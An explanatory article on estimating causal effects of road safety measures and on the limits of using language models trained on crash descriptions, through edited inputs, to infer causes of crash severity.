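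Davis and colleagues tested the method on simulated left-turn crashes, where the amount of oncoming traffic affects crashes through the gap a driver turns into. When oncoming traffic doubled from 200 to 400 vehicles an hour, the method predicted 67% more crashes, whereas a statistical model fitted to real crashes predicted 29% more. At 1,000 vehicles an hour, the two increases were 109% and 81%. They call the results "roughly similar", but at 400 vehicles an hour the method's predicted increase was more than twice the statistical model's. The method also cannot account for crashes that happen only under conditions the measure itself creates, because the file contains no such crashes to give extra weight to.

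## How a safety measure changes crashes across many roads

Comparing crash counts on roads with and without a safety measure includes both the crashes it prevents and the crashes it causes, while re-running old crashes misses the ones it causes. But if a street's speed limit was lowered in 2023, the analyst cannot observe how many crashes it would have had in 2024 at the old limit, and has to estimate that number from other streets or from the same street in earlier years.

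Let Y(1) be a street's crashes over some period with the measure, Y(0) its crashes without it, and E the average over all the streets. Suppose the streets would average ten crashes each without the measure and eight with it. The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is then two fewer crashes per street, and the crash modification factor, E[Y(1)] / E[Y(0)], is 0.8.

### When other roads can stand in

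Using other streets as the comparison requires three assumptions, of which *no unmeasured confounding* fails most often. It means that, among streets with the same values of the adjustment set, those with and without the measure would have the same average crash risk if none had it. *Reliability of Safety Management Methods* (Srinivasan, Gross and Bahar, 2016), a guide for the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), gives the example of chevron signs on bends. If the bends with chevrons also have the worst roadside hazards, and the data omit those hazards, the chevrons may appear to make cars run off the road.

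*Overlap* means that every kind of street in the analysis had some chance of getting the measure and some chance of not getting it. If a city lowers the speed limit on every street with a school, there are no school streets left at the old limit for comparison. A statistical model will still produce an estimate of the effect on those streets, but only by extrapolating from streets without schools.

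The remaining assumption is *no spillover*, meaning that a measure on one road does not change crashes on the others. German researchers tested new motorway speed limits in the state of Hesse in the 1980s. *The effect of speed limits on accident frequency on the German Autobahn* (Metz-Peeters, 2022) reports that crash rates fell on the test roads but rose on parallel roads, perhaps because some drivers moved there to avoid the limits. Counting crashes only on the test roads would miss that increase. Using the parallel roads as the comparison would be worse, because every crash that moved there would make the limits look more effective.

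Randomly choosing which roads get a measure would deal with confounding and overlap, though not with spillover. Highway agencies rarely do this. Germany's federal road research institute came fairly close in the 1970s, when it put a mandatory 130 km/h limit on half of almost 3,000 km of motorway and swapped the halves after a year. With the limit, there were about 10% fewer injury crashes and about 20% fewer people killed or severely injured.

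### Alcohol, darkness and deaths

Without an experiment, the analyst has to adjust for confounders. In a hypothetical crash dataset, for example, alcohol-related crashes are much deadlier than sober ones, but they also happen mostly at night.

| | Sober crashes | Share fatal | Alcohol crashes | Share fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 1% | 20 | 2% |
| Night | 100 | 5% | 80 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 1.4% | 100 | 8.4% |

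The raw ratio of the two fatality rates is 8.4 / 1.4 = 6, but the ratio is 2 among day crashes and also 2 among night crashes. To get a single adjusted figure, the analyst applies both sets of rates to the same mix of crashes, a step known as *standardisation*. With the file's mix of 920 day crashes and 180 night crashes, the sober rates would make 1.65% of crashes fatal and the alcohol rates 3.3%, so the standardised ratio is 2. The rest of the sixfold difference comes from the time of day, because night crashes are five times as deadly whether or not anyone has been drinking.

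Time of day is an easy choice for the adjustment set because drinking does not affect it. Seat belt use is harder to classify because the same column in the crash file could record a confounder or a consequence of drinking. If people who drink and drive are also people who never wear a belt, belt use is a confounder and belongs in the set, but if drinking makes people forget their belts, belt use is a consequence of the treatment and, like impact speed, has to be left out.

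### What a file of crashes leaves out

Even the adjusted ratio of 2 applies only once a crash has happened. The chance of a fatal crash on a trip is the chance of crashing multiplied by the chance that the crash is fatal. If drinking also makes a crash five times as likely, it multiplies the risk of a fatal crash per trip by ten, but the factor of five can't be determined from the file.

Restricting the data to crashes can also distort the ratio. It may take a worse hazard to make a sober driver crash, such as ice or an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. Sober drivers' crashes would then be unusually violent because of these hazards, and alcohol would look less dangerous than it is.

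The same problem can make a good measure look harmful. Suppose a road has 90 mild crashes and 10 severe ones, and a measure prevents 50 of the mild ones and 2 of the severe ones. That leaves 40 mild and 8 severe, so the severe share rises from 10% to 16.7% even though severe crashes have fallen by a fifth. An analyst who studied only the severity of recorded crashes would conclude that the measure makes crashes more severe. A severity model trained on the same records, including a language model fine-tuned on crash reports, would have the same error. Counting crashes per road or per kilometre driven, and including the roads that had none, avoids it.

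### Regression to the mean

Comparing a road with its own past avoids many differences between roads, but it can overstate the effect of a safety measure. Agencies tend to treat a site after a few bad years, which are partly bad luck. Crashes would then usually fall even if the agency did nothing, a tendency called *regression to the mean*.

Srinivasan and colleagues showed the size of regression to the mean with ten years of simulated crashes at sites where nobody changed anything, so the true crash modification factor was 1. They chose groups of sites with high or low crash counts and compared the first five years with the last five.

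| Sites chosen | Crashes, first five years | Crashes, last five years | Simple before-after factor | Empirical Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with many crashes | 338 | 237 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 100 with many crashes | 618 | 499 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| 50 with few crashes | 180 | 219 | 1.21 | 0.91 |
| 100 with few crashes | 355 | 459 | 1.29 | 0.95 |

The simple comparison made it look as if a safety measure had prevented 30% of crashes at the 50 worst sites, although there was no measure. It would also have made a measure look harmful at the quiet sites.

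The last column uses the *empirical Bayes* method. According to Texas A&M University's *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021), British researchers introduced it to road safety in 1981, and the engineer Ezra Hauer refined it over the following decade or so. It combines the site's own crash count with a prediction from similar untreated sites:

expected crashes = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed.

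The prediction comes from a *safety performance function*, a regression equation that relates crashes to traffic volume and the features of the road. The weight w depends on how much similar sites differ in their underlying crash risk. If they are nearly identical, an unusual count is probably due to chance, so most of the weight goes to the prediction. The site's own count gets more weight as the differences between sites grow.

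Suppose the equation predicts 4 crashes for a junction over three years, but the junction had 8. If luck and real differences between junctions contribute equally to the spread of the counts, the weight is 0.5 and the expected number is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. If the city then installs a measure and the junction has 5 crashes in the next three years, the factor is 5/6, or 0.83. The simple comparison gives 5/8, or 0.63, which implies a reduction more than twice as large.

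The method also accounts for changes in traffic. If growing traffic raises the prediction from 4 to 4.4, the expected number without the measure rises in proportion from 6 to 6.6, and the factor becomes 0.76. One junction is still far too little evidence, because a site that averages six crashes will have five or fewer almost half the time by chance. Analysts therefore add up the observed and expected crashes over many sites.

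The correction usually shrinks the apparent benefit in real evaluations. Srinivasan and colleagues compared the empirical Bayes results of seven studies with a before-after method that corrected only for traffic volume. The volume-only method showed the larger reduction in 23 of 31 comparisons, and in 13 of them by more than a quarter. At 89 bends in Connecticut with improved signs and markings, a simple before-after comparison gives a 42% reduction in injury and fatal crashes, while the empirical Bayes method gives 25%.

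Nobody knows the true effect at those bends, and the guide treats the empirical Bayes figure as better partly because of the simulation. But the simulation chose sites only by their crash counts, whereas a real engineer may also choose a junction because a supermarket is about to open beside it. The method can use traffic counts to adjust for the extra cars, but it can't adjust for extra pedestrians if nobody counted them.

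### Published factors and their star ratings

Engineers usually look up a crash modification factor (CMF) instead of estimating it themselves. The CMF Clearinghouse, a Federal Highway Administration database, contains every factor published since 2010 that meets its criteria, and many older ones. Its staff search journals and conference papers throughout the year and accept only studies based on actual crashes, not on near misses or changes in speed. In the user guide's example, a junction with stop signs is expected to have 5.2 crashes a year, and the factor for installing a traffic signal is 0.56. The expected number with the signal is therefore 5.2 × 0.56, or about 2.9 crashes a year.

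The factor of 0.56 covers all crashes, but a signal affects each type of crash differently. The factor is 0.23 for angle crashes, where one car hits another from the side, and about 1.58 for rear-end crashes, because a signal makes drivers stop suddenly in front of each other. Red light cameras had a similar effect in Scottsdale, Arizona, where Srinivasan and colleagues report an empirical Bayes factor of 0.83 for angle crashes and 1.45 for rear-end crashes.

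The CMF Clearinghouse rates each factor from one to five stars, which since February 2021 have been based on a score out of 150. An ordinary study can earn up to 55 points for the amount of data, 75 for design and statistical method, and 20 for statistical significance. A factor needs 75 points for three stars and 135 for five. When the staff applied the new score to existing factors, about 16% of those with three stars or more dropped to two or fewer. Ratings changed most often because a study had not reported how many crashes or sites it used.

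The individual scores are more informative than the stars. In the CMF Clearinghouse's *Before-After Rating Fields*, one study earned 25 points for dealing with regression to the mean but only 5 for spillover. In the Clearinghouse's *Cross Section Rating Fields*, a factor from a comparison of different sites got no points for considering omitted variables. Full marks for data and statistical significance total 75, so a factor could in principle earn three stars without any points for design and method. An engineer who accepts any factor with three stars may therefore be using one from a study that did little about confounding.

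The stars also rate the quality of a study, not how well its result applies to a particular road. Three factors for adding a left-turn lane all have five stars, but they are 0.65 in rural areas, 0.71 at urban junctions with stop signs and 0.91 at urban junctions with signals. An analyst who used the rural factor at an urban junction with signals would predict a 35% reduction in crashes, when 9% is more likely. The FHWA advises practitioners to read the underlying research and not to choose a factor by its stars alone.

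Analysts usually combine crash modification factors by multiplying them, so two measures with factors of 0.8 give 0.64. This overstates the benefit if, for example, rumble strips and brighter edge lines would save the same drifting drivers, because the second measure then adds nothing and the combined factor is still 0.8.

### Machine learning for causal effects

Regression to the mean is only one consequence of how agencies choose sites, so another approach is to model the choice itself. *Doubly robust* methods combine a model of the crash counts with a model of which sites get the measure, and can give a sound estimate if either model is right. *Quantifying the causal effect of speed cameras on road traffic accidents* (2017) used such a method and estimated that cameras reduced collisions at their sites by up to 30% on average. Newer studies fit both models with machine learning, so the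 analyst does not have to specify in advance how each variable affects crashes.

Such studies are still uncommon. *A Systematic Review of Causal Machine Learning Approaches in Road Crash Analysis* (Ogbonnia, Ojerinde and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 articles, most of which only predict crashes or explain a model's predictions. It also reports that researchers keep confusing a variable's importance in a prediction with its causal effect. For example, a speed limit sign can be a good predictor of crashes simply because engineers put signs on dangerous roads.

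*Double machine learning* separates the two. It assumes that

Y = θT + g(X) + ε and T = m(X) + v,

where Y is the number of crashes, T the treatment, X the adjustment set, and ε and v whatever is left over. The functions g and m can have almost any shape. One program learns to predict crashes from X, and another learns to predict the treatment from X. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual value and regresses the leftover crashes on the leftover treatment. The slope is θ, the average treatment effect of one more unit of T. Predictions for each part of the data come from models trained on the other parts, so that the programs cannot simply memorise the answers.

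*An Integrated Causal Inference Framework for Traffic Safety Modeling* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to roadside greenery in the Miami area. The study divided the area into 1,042 squares of 2 km by 2 km, counted the crashes in each from 2021 to 2023, and used about 220,000 street images to measure how much of the view was green. A one-standard-deviation increase in greenery, or about four percentage points of the image, reduced crashes by an estimated 6.4 per square (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 10.7). Ordinary linear regression put the reduction at 13.5 per square.

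Sun and colleagues state their assumptions openly, but these are hard to meet. Their variables describe poverty, population and the contents of the images, but not traffic counts, so they use the share of the image filled by cars as a proxy for traffic. They also selected variables partly by how strongly they correlated with crashes. Correlation cannot distinguish a confounder from a consequence of greenery, such as the number of pedestrians in the images if greener streets attract walkers. Many car trips cross several squares, so greenery in one could also spill over and affect driving in the next. Flexible models gave an estimate about half the size of the linear one, but they can adjust only for what is in the data. It is also unclear how a city should act on the result, because planting trees, sowing grass and narrowing the road would all make the view greener but might affect crashes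 differently.

Metz-Peeters examined a more clearly defined treatment, a local speed limit of 120 km/h on German motorways that otherwise have no limit. She divided about half the network into 500-metre segments and combined crashes from 2017 to 2019 with data on traffic, weather, slopes, ramps and road surface. In the raw data, segments with the limit had 9% more injury crashes than unrestricted ones.

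The analysis uses a *causal forest*, a large collection of decision trees. It first subtracts predictions, as double machine learning does. Each tree then splits the segments into groups so that the effect of the limit differs as much as possible between groups. Each tree uses one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects. To estimate the effect for a given segment, the forest gives the most weight to segments that often end up in the same group as that segment.

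Engineers put speed limits on dangerous stretches for reasons that no database fully records. Metz-Peeters allows for the resulting confounding but assumes that segments with a limit would have had more crashes without it than comparable unrestricted segments. The true reduction is then at least as large as the estimate. This assumption is easier to defend than assuming no confounding, but it can fail where a limit exists for another reason, such as noise near a town, and drivers there were already careful. It could also fail if the analysis compared very dangerous unrestricted segments with safer ones that have a limit. To avoid such comparisons, Metz-Peeters dropped the 72 segments whose estimated probability of having a limit was 95% or more.

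The 2022 version of the study estimated that severe crash rates fell by 21% and fatal crash rates by 24%. Ruhr University Bochum's *Fewer Traffic Deaths with a Speed Limit of 75* (2025) reports the results of the version published in 2025 as 9% fewer crashes with minor injuries, 26% fewer with severe injuries and 35% fewer fatal crashes. The 1970s experiment also suggests that a speed limit reduces crashes, although its limit was 130 km/h and the cars were very different. The findings for particular kinds of road changed more between the two versions. In 2022 the effects were statistically significant only on busier roads, whereas the 2025 results suggest that limits work especially well on quieter ones.

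The 2025 estimates imply about 53 fewer fatal crashes a year if applied to all unrestricted stretches. But a general speed limit is a different treatment from a local one. Local signs warn of danger, and they might lose that effect if every road had the same limit, so crashes could rise on stretches that are already restricted. Driving might also become calmer everywhere. Metz-Peeters says that data on local limits cannot show whether either would happen, and this would still be true if a language model ran the analysis from a typed question.

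### Roads are not drivers

An average over roads can also mislead about the people who use them. Davis used his simulation of pedestrians who run into the road to calculate a collision probability for each of 25 residential streets, based on measured speeds and traffic volumes. When he fitted an ordinary regression across the streets, traffic volume had a large effect, but mean speed added almost nothing (coefficient 0.005, standard error 0.015). An analyst with only these results might conclude that speed on such streets does not endanger pedestrians.

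In the simulation, however, speed usually determines whether the car hits the pedestrian. When Davis raised the mean speed on a single street and changed nothing else, the collision risk rose steadily. It rose faster on busy streets than on quiet ones, while the regression gave speed the same effect everywhere. The busiest street also had ten times the traffic of the quietest, whereas mean speeds differed by a factor of two at most, so the differences in traffic hid the effect of speed. The *ecological fallacy* is the assumption that a pattern across groups also holds for their members. Davis suggests that choosing streets with a range of speeds at each level of traffic would probably have revealed the effect, but an analyst would need to know something about how collisions occur to think of doing so.

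Combining data from different roads can reverse a result. Davis constructed a before-and-after study of the two streets where he had simulated a 25 mph limit, counting how many encounters between a car and a pedestrian ended in a collision.

| | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safer street | 22 of 2,190 (1.0%) | 4 of 820 (0.5%) |
| More dangerous street | 24 of 370 (6.5%) | 76 of 1,380 (5.5%) |
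| Both streets | 46 of 2,560 (1.8%) | 80 of 2,200 (3.6%) |

The risk decreases on each street but doubles overall, because most of the encounters now take place on the more dangerous street. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*. Which figure a city should use depends on why the pedestrians moved. If the new limit drew them to the more dangerous street, perhaps by making it seem safer, then the limit increased the overall risk. If they would have moved anyway, the city should compare each street's risk before and after the new limit. The counts are identical in both cases, so the city needs other evidence of why the pedestrians moved.

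## What a model's changed prediction means when a crash description is edited

Researchers have also turned crash records into text and trained language models to predict injury severity from each description. They can then make an *input edit*, which means changing one fact in the description and measuring how the model's prediction changes. Suppose a model gives a severe injury a probability of 60% when the description says the driver was drunk, and 20% when it says the driver was sober. The 40-point difference looks like the effect of alcohol.

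The practice goes back at least to CrashLLM, a 2024 system whose developers described their results as "what-if causal analyses". They further trained an existing language model, Llama 2, on crash descriptions. *CrashSage* (Zhen and Yang, 2025) reports that the developers then made controlled changes to the descriptions and observed how the predictions changed. Zhen and Yang object that this reveals nothing about the model's internal reasoning. That is a fair complaint about transparency, but the causal problem would remain even if every step of the calculation were visible.

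### From a crash record to a label

*Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TrafficSafe, a larger system built on the same idea and later published as SafeTraffic Copilot. Its data cover 58,903 crashes from 2022, with 16,188 in Washington State and 42,715 in Illinois.

The source files split the data on each crash into separate tables for the event, the road, the vehicles and the people. The researchers joined the tables and had GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, write up the entries as four paragraphs of about 100 words each. GPT-4 supplied missing details, such as the number of lanes, from a satellite image.

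One description is of a collision between three vans in Bremerton, Washington, on a February afternoon. It gives the speed limit, the daily traffic, the dry road surface and the drivers' ages. It also says that one van had stopped in traffic, that the airbags did not open, and that seat belt use is unknown. The correct labels are no people injured, no apparent injury and rear-end collision.

Saroj, Govindu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee* that such a description is different from an officer's narrative, though it reads like one. The generated text contains little beyond the coded fields. If the pedestrian in the invented crash came out from behind a van and the form had no box for that, the description would leave it out.

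To restrict the model to fixed answers, the TrafficSafe researchers added a symbol to its vocabulary for each one. Severity has five, from no apparent injury to fatal. During fine-tuning, the model receives a description followed by the correct symbol, and the training program adjusts a small set of added weights to make that symbol more probable. For a new description, the model computes a score z for each label and converts the scores to probabilities:

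P(label k | text) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

summed over all the labels j. The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and Zhao and colleagues call its probability the model's confidence. In Pearl's hierarchy this is an answer to a question of association, because it estimates how often each label goes with descriptions of that kind.

### How good the predictions are

Researchers usually score these models by *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. For fatal crashes, precision is the share of the model's "fatal" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of fatal crashes that the model labels "fatal".

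TrafficSafe's F1 was on average 42% higher than that of the older methods Zhao and colleagues tried. For severity, its F1 was 64% in Washington and 57% in Illinois, compared with 55% and 40% for the best older method. The largest gain was for crash type in Washington, where TrafficSafe scored 76% and no older method scored above 33%.

That last gain is hard to believe. A random forest, one of the older methods, picked the right crash type in 74% of cases, compared with 76% for TrafficSafe, yet its F1 was only 27%. With 74% accuracy, an F1 that weights each type by its frequency can't be lower than about 63%. The older methods' F1 scores are therefore probably unweighted averages over the 14 types and not comparable with TrafficSafe's. In Illinois, where the scores look comparable, TrafficSafe led by 74% to 68%.

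Zhao and colleagues also conclude that TrafficSafe's confidence score can represent a crash's real-world level of risk. When the model labelled a crash fatal with a confidence above 60%, it was right 97.6% of the time. But that percentage depends on the mix of crashes in the test data, and they had removed most of the crashes without injuries because these would have far outnumbered the rest.

Suppose a model labels 60% of fatal crashes and 1% of all other crashes as fatal. If 20% of crashes are fatal, about 94% of its "fatal" labels are correct. If only 0.53% of crashes are fatal, about 24% of those labels are correct.

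The 0.53% figure is the actual share in Tennessee. Saroj and colleagues adapted TrafficSafe's method to the state's records of 624,392 crashes over three years, 78.5% of which involved no apparent injury. They drew three samples, fine-tuned a model on part of each, and tested it on other crashes from the same sample.

| Sample | Test crashes | Fatal crashes in test | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | F1 for fatal crashes |
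|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,000 | 10 | 81.8% | 46.8% | 17.4% |
| Similar numbers from each county | 2,940 | 22 | 80.1% | 46.3% | 26.7% |
| Equal numbers of each severity | 2,465 | 493 | 57.7% | 57.7% | 65.9% |

Weighted F1 weights each severity class by its size, while macro F1 weights all five equally. The weighted scores near 80% come mostly from crashes without injuries. In the random sample, the model was right in 81.4% of cases, but a program that always predicted "no apparent injury" would have been right in 78.8%.

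The scores for fatal crashes in the first two rows are too uncertain to rank. A model that found two of the ten deaths and raised eleven false alarms would score 17.4%, and finding one more death would raise that to 25%. When Saroj and colleagues trained and tested a model on the same random sample, its F1 for fatal crashes was 98.5%. That suggests the model can memorise individual deaths without learning much that applies to new ones.

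The Tennessee results don't refute the 97.6% figure, because they come from another state and a different mix of crashes, and they count every fatal crash, not just the confident labels. A model can be right nearly every time it confidently predicts a death and still miss most deaths. But a highway agency can't assume that TrafficSafe's precision would hold for its own unfiltered crash file.

### Editing drivers in Michigan

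Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning*, edited the descriptions of two-vehicle crashes in Michigan that they gave to a model. Police officers there record a hazardous action for each driver, such as failing to yield, on the crash report form. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to predict the recorded action from a description of the crash, using 582,307 crashes from 2019 to 2023. The model was right in 80% of test cases, compared with 71% for the best older method.

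They then rewrote all 87,347 test descriptions in three ways. In the first version only one driver, chosen at random, was distracted, in the second both were distracted, and in the third both were 16 or 17 years old. The table gives the main changes in the median predicted probability of each label.

| Edit | Label | Change in median probability |
|---|---|---|
| One driver distracted | General unsafe driving | +46% |
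| | No hazardous action | −18% |
| Both drivers distracted | Both drivers took hazardous actions | +57% |
| | General unsafe driving | +27% |
| | Lane and direction violations | +22% |
| Both drivers aged 16 or 17 | Speed and stopping violations | +16% |
| | Right-of-way and traffic control violations | +9% |
| | General unsafe driving | −13% |

These are relative changes, so a rise of 46% might mean a move from 2% to 2.9%. Because the probabilities must add up to one, when one label's probability rises, others must fall. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against reading the shifts as independent changes in how likely each action is. With both drivers distracted, for example, the median probability that neither had done anything hazardous rose by 3.5%, which they attribute to this constraint rather than to a real reduction in risk.

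The model also missed nearly all of the 2,515 test cases labelled general unsafe driving, the label whose probability rose most when a description was edited to make one driver distracted. Its F1 for that label was 0.01. The shift could still be meaningful, because a label's probability can carry information even if it is never the highest of the seven. One check would be whether officers chose the label more often in crashes where they had recorded a distracted driver.

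Even a confirmed shift in the model's prediction might reflect how officers fill out crash forms more than how crashes happen. The "general unsafe driving" category consists of the codes for careless and reckless driving, and an officer who has noted that a driver was distracted has an obvious reason to choose "careless". The model could learn this pattern from the forms without learning anything about how distraction causes crashes.

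### Deleting sentences in TrafficSafe

TrafficSafe's main results come from *sentence-level attribution*. This method uses the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory, to divide the probability the model gives to a label among groups of sentences in the description. A group's contribution is the average change in that probability when the group is added to the text, taken over all the orders in which the groups could be added.

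Suppose the probability of a severe injury is 10% when the text mentions neither alcohol nor a work zone, 30% with only the alcohol sentence, 14% with only the work zone sentence and 60% with both. Adding alcohol raises the probability by 20 points if it comes first and by 46 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 33 points. The work zone adds 4 or 30 points, for an average of 17. The two contributions add up to the full rise of 50 points. With 12 or 14 groups, the combinations are far too many to run for every crash, so Zhao and colleagues estimate the averages from a sample.

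Zhao and colleagues found that blood alcohol accounted for about 25% of the total contribution to predictions of serious and fatal crashes. A work zone contributed 3 points when the driver was sober and 22 points when the driver had been drinking. The average predicted risk in work zones was 44% for sober drivers and 78% for drivers who had been drinking. Among driver behaviours, aggressive driving contributed the most, at 14 points, while distractions such as phone use contributed only 3. They suggest that these findings could support mandatory alcohol testing in work zones.

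Removing the sentence about alcohol leaves it unstated whether the driver was sober, so the model's prediction reflects whatever usually goes with the rest of the description. A sentence's contribution may therefore differ from the change in prediction when the sentence is edited, for example by replacing "drunk" with "sober".

In CrashSage, Zhen and Yang score each word by using the model's gradients to estimate how much the output would change without it. They describe a high score as a sign that the word is associated with severity. *Safety-oriented and explainable machine learning for KSI crash risk prediction* uses Shapley-based scores to study deaths and serious injuries in the United Kingdom. It states more explicitly that its ranking of factors reflects their importance to the model and does not imply causality.

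### From a changed prediction to an effect

Let T be the fact that the analyst edits, with 1 for a driver who had been drinking and 0 for a sober one, and let C be everything else in the description. If f is the probability the model gives to a severe injury, the edit measures

f(1, C) − f(0, C).

The causal effect among crashes with that description is

P(severe | do(T = 1), C) − P(severe | do(T = 0), C).

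To treat the first as the second, an analyst has to accept four premises.

1. The model's probabilities match how often severe injuries occur in real crashes with each description.
2. Crashes like the edited one appear in the data often enough for the model to have learned about them.
3. C includes every confounder of the edited fact and the injury.
4. C includes no consequence of the edited fact, and nothing in the text gives away the injury.

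Even if all four hold, the answer concerns only severity once a crash has happened.

TrafficSafe's probabilities do not satisfy the first premise outside its rebalanced data. For crashes with just one of five risk factors, such as being on a freeway, its average predicted risk of a severe outcome was 59%. In Tennessee, only 2.7% of all crashes were serious or fatal. If researchers rebalance the data by selecting crashes only by severity, they multiply the odds of a severe injury by the same factor for every description. This changes the percentage-point difference between the predictions before and after an edit, but not the ratio of their odds.

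The second premise is the overlap assumption from studies of roads, and it is easy to violate without noticing because a language model returns a probability for any text. About 4% of the drivers in Michigan were distracted. If drivers were distracted independently of each other, both would be distracted in about one crash in 600, but the edit made both drivers distracted in every crash. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data for a full analysis of pedestrians or freeways, but they recommend TrafficSafe's "what-if" analysis as a reliable way to fill the gap. The model's predictions for such cases are extrapolations, and they look the same as its predictions for common crashes.

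An edit can also make a description contradict itself. TrafficSafe's text has a sentence on blood alcohol, but driving under the influence also counts as a driver behaviour. If an analyst changes only the blood alcohol to zero, the description may still list driving under the influence as the driver's behaviour.

Edits handle confounders better than raw comparisons do. When the analyst changes "drunk" to "sober", the hour, the road and the weather stay the same. But an edit can't control for what the text leaves out. In the Bremerton description, seat belt use is unknown for all three drivers. If people who drink and drive also tend to go without belts, the model can learn to predict worse injuries from drinking partly for that reason, and changing the driver to sober also removes the predicted harm of the missing belt. In Michigan, Chen and colleagues left out alcohol, drugs and fatigue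 because officers rarely record them. A tired driver may be more easily distracted and more likely to drift out of the lane, so the change in prediction after an edit to distraction may include some of the effect of fatigue.

The fourth premise is more clearly false. TrafficSafe's descriptions can include whether an airbag opened and whether anyone was thrown from the vehicle. Both details are recorded after the crash and depend on how violent it was. Saroj and colleagues therefore call this kind of task retrospective classification rather than prediction, and recommend checking the text for anything that reveals the injury.

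To see how much a sentence about an airbag can distort an edit, suppose that speeding makes impacts harder, so an airbag opens in 60% of speeding crashes and in 20% of other crashes.

| | Severe injury, speeding | Severe injury, not speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag opened | 10% | 8% |
| No airbag opened | 2% | 1.5% |
| All crashes | 6.8% | 2.8% |

If there is no confounding, speeding raises the chance of a severe injury by 4 percentage points. An edit that removes speeding from the description but keeps the airbag sentence changes the prediction by 2 points if the airbag opened and by half a point if it did not. Averaged over the speeding crashes, the change is 1.4 points, about a third of the real effect.

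Researchers can remove some of this information beforehand. Zhen and Yang separate injuries and vehicle damage from the text about conditions before the crash and the mechanics of the collision. This helps, but the mechanics of a collision also depend on speed. Chen and colleagues chose 18 variables to describe the situation before the crash, but one of them is the crash type. If distraction causes rear-end crashes, an edit that adds distraction but keeps the original crash type blocks part of distraction's effect.

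The way officers collect a fact can also reveal the outcome. TrafficSafe puts drivers with no alcohol in their blood in the same category as drivers who were not tested. The alcohol sentence contributes almost nothing for this category but about 45 points for drivers who had drunk less than the legal limit, and Zhao and colleagues note that the contribution rises regardless of the amount. If alcohol itself were responsible, one would expect larger amounts to contribute more. Police and hospitals may instead test more drivers after serious crashes, so that any positive result suggests a serious crash. The published contributions are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

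The recommendation to test drivers in work zones also needs more evidence. An agency would have to know how many drivers pass through work zones after drinking, how much more often they crash there, and how many would stay sober because of the tests. Changing "drunk" to "sober" in a crash record assumes that the tests would have kept that driver sober.

### What an input edit is good for

Editing a crash description is a reliable way to learn how the model behaves. The analyst changes one part of the text, keeps the rest fixed and observes the output, which is an experiment on the model, though not on drivers. A model's written explanation is less reliable because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it may sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. If changing the airbag sentence moves a severity prediction more than changing the speed does, the model relies on information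 from after the crash.

Edits are also an easy way to choose what to study next. The combination of alcohol and work zones might deserve a study even if TrafficSafe exaggerates its effect. An agency could first check whether the pattern appears in crashes from another year, separating drivers who tested negative from those who were not tested. Ranking factors by edits is only a starting point, because a strong confounder can put a harmless factor at the top and a sentence about a consequence can make a dangerous factor rank too low.

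Under the right conditions, an edit can approximate a causal effect. In the earlier file of 1,100 crashes, alcohol doubled the share of fatal crashes both by day and by night, although the raw ratio was six. Suppose time of day is the only confounder, and a model has learned the correct rates from descriptions that include it. Editing every description to say "sober" then gives an average fatality probability of 1.65%, and editing them all to say "alcohol" gives 3.3%. This is the same standardised ratio of 2 as before, calculated with the language model instead of the table. If the descriptions leave out the time of day, the edits produce the raw ratio of six.

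The analyst must therefore choose the adjustment set before writing the descriptions, and leave out everything the treatment could have changed. A language model does not make that choice easier, although it may be able to adjust for confounders that appear only in an officer's narrative. The estimated effect can still be wrong when the description includes the right variables, because training rewards correct labels rather than correct responses to a change in one fact. If drinking and darkness usually occur together, the model might attribute too much of the danger to darkness and too little to alcohol. Double machine learning reduces this error by predicting the treatment as well as the outcome.

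Even a correct edit answers only an interventional question. In the same example, changing "alcohol" to "sober" for a night crash lowers the probability of a death from 10% to 5%. If someone did die in that crash, the formula from Tian and Pearl gives a probability of at least 50% that the death would not have occurred if the driver had been sober. The input edit can't use the death as evidence, because the description leaves out the outcome the model has to predict. To answer the counterfactual question, the model would have to work back from the death to what was unusual about that crash, a step called abduction.

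## How well language models reason counterfactually in text

A language model can sometimes say correctly what would have happened in a crash without abduction, which means inferring unstated facts from what did happen. It might recall a common causal fact, such as that drink-driving causes crashes, or apply the stated change to a complete description and calculate the result. Abduction is necessary only when the description omits a fact that affects the outcome.

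A model relying on recall might blame alcohol when another car hits the drunk driver from behind at a red light, but working out what would have happened to a sober driver shows that alcohol was not a cause. In the invented crash, nobody recorded the driver's reaction time, so a model must also infer which reaction times are consistent with the collision, a step called abduction. Researchers call nearly all tests of recall, calculation and abduction tests of counterfactual reasoning, so a high score can overstate how well a model reasons counterfactually.

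### Recall and calculation

Some early scores were very high. Kıcıman and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT models scored 92% on counterfactual questions about everyday and synthetic scenarios, as cited in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026). In their survey of causality in text, Zhao and colleagues note that such evaluations used CRASS, a set of multiple-choice questions that typically state one event and ask what would have happened without it. They argue that success on CRASS does not show that a model can handle long descriptions, interacting events or unobserved factors. *Compressed Causal Reasoning* (Nwaiwu, Jongsawat and Tungkasthan, 2025) similarly describes CRASS as a test of whether an outcome is plausible, without explicit causal structure.

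*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced every noun in CRASS with a placeholder such as X₁. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.6 percentage points across nine large models, including Llama-4-Maverick, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning. But people would also struggle to say what would have happened if an X₁ had not hit an X₂, because the answer depends on whether X₁ is a lorry or a football. The drop shows that CRASS mainly tests knowledge of everyday things.

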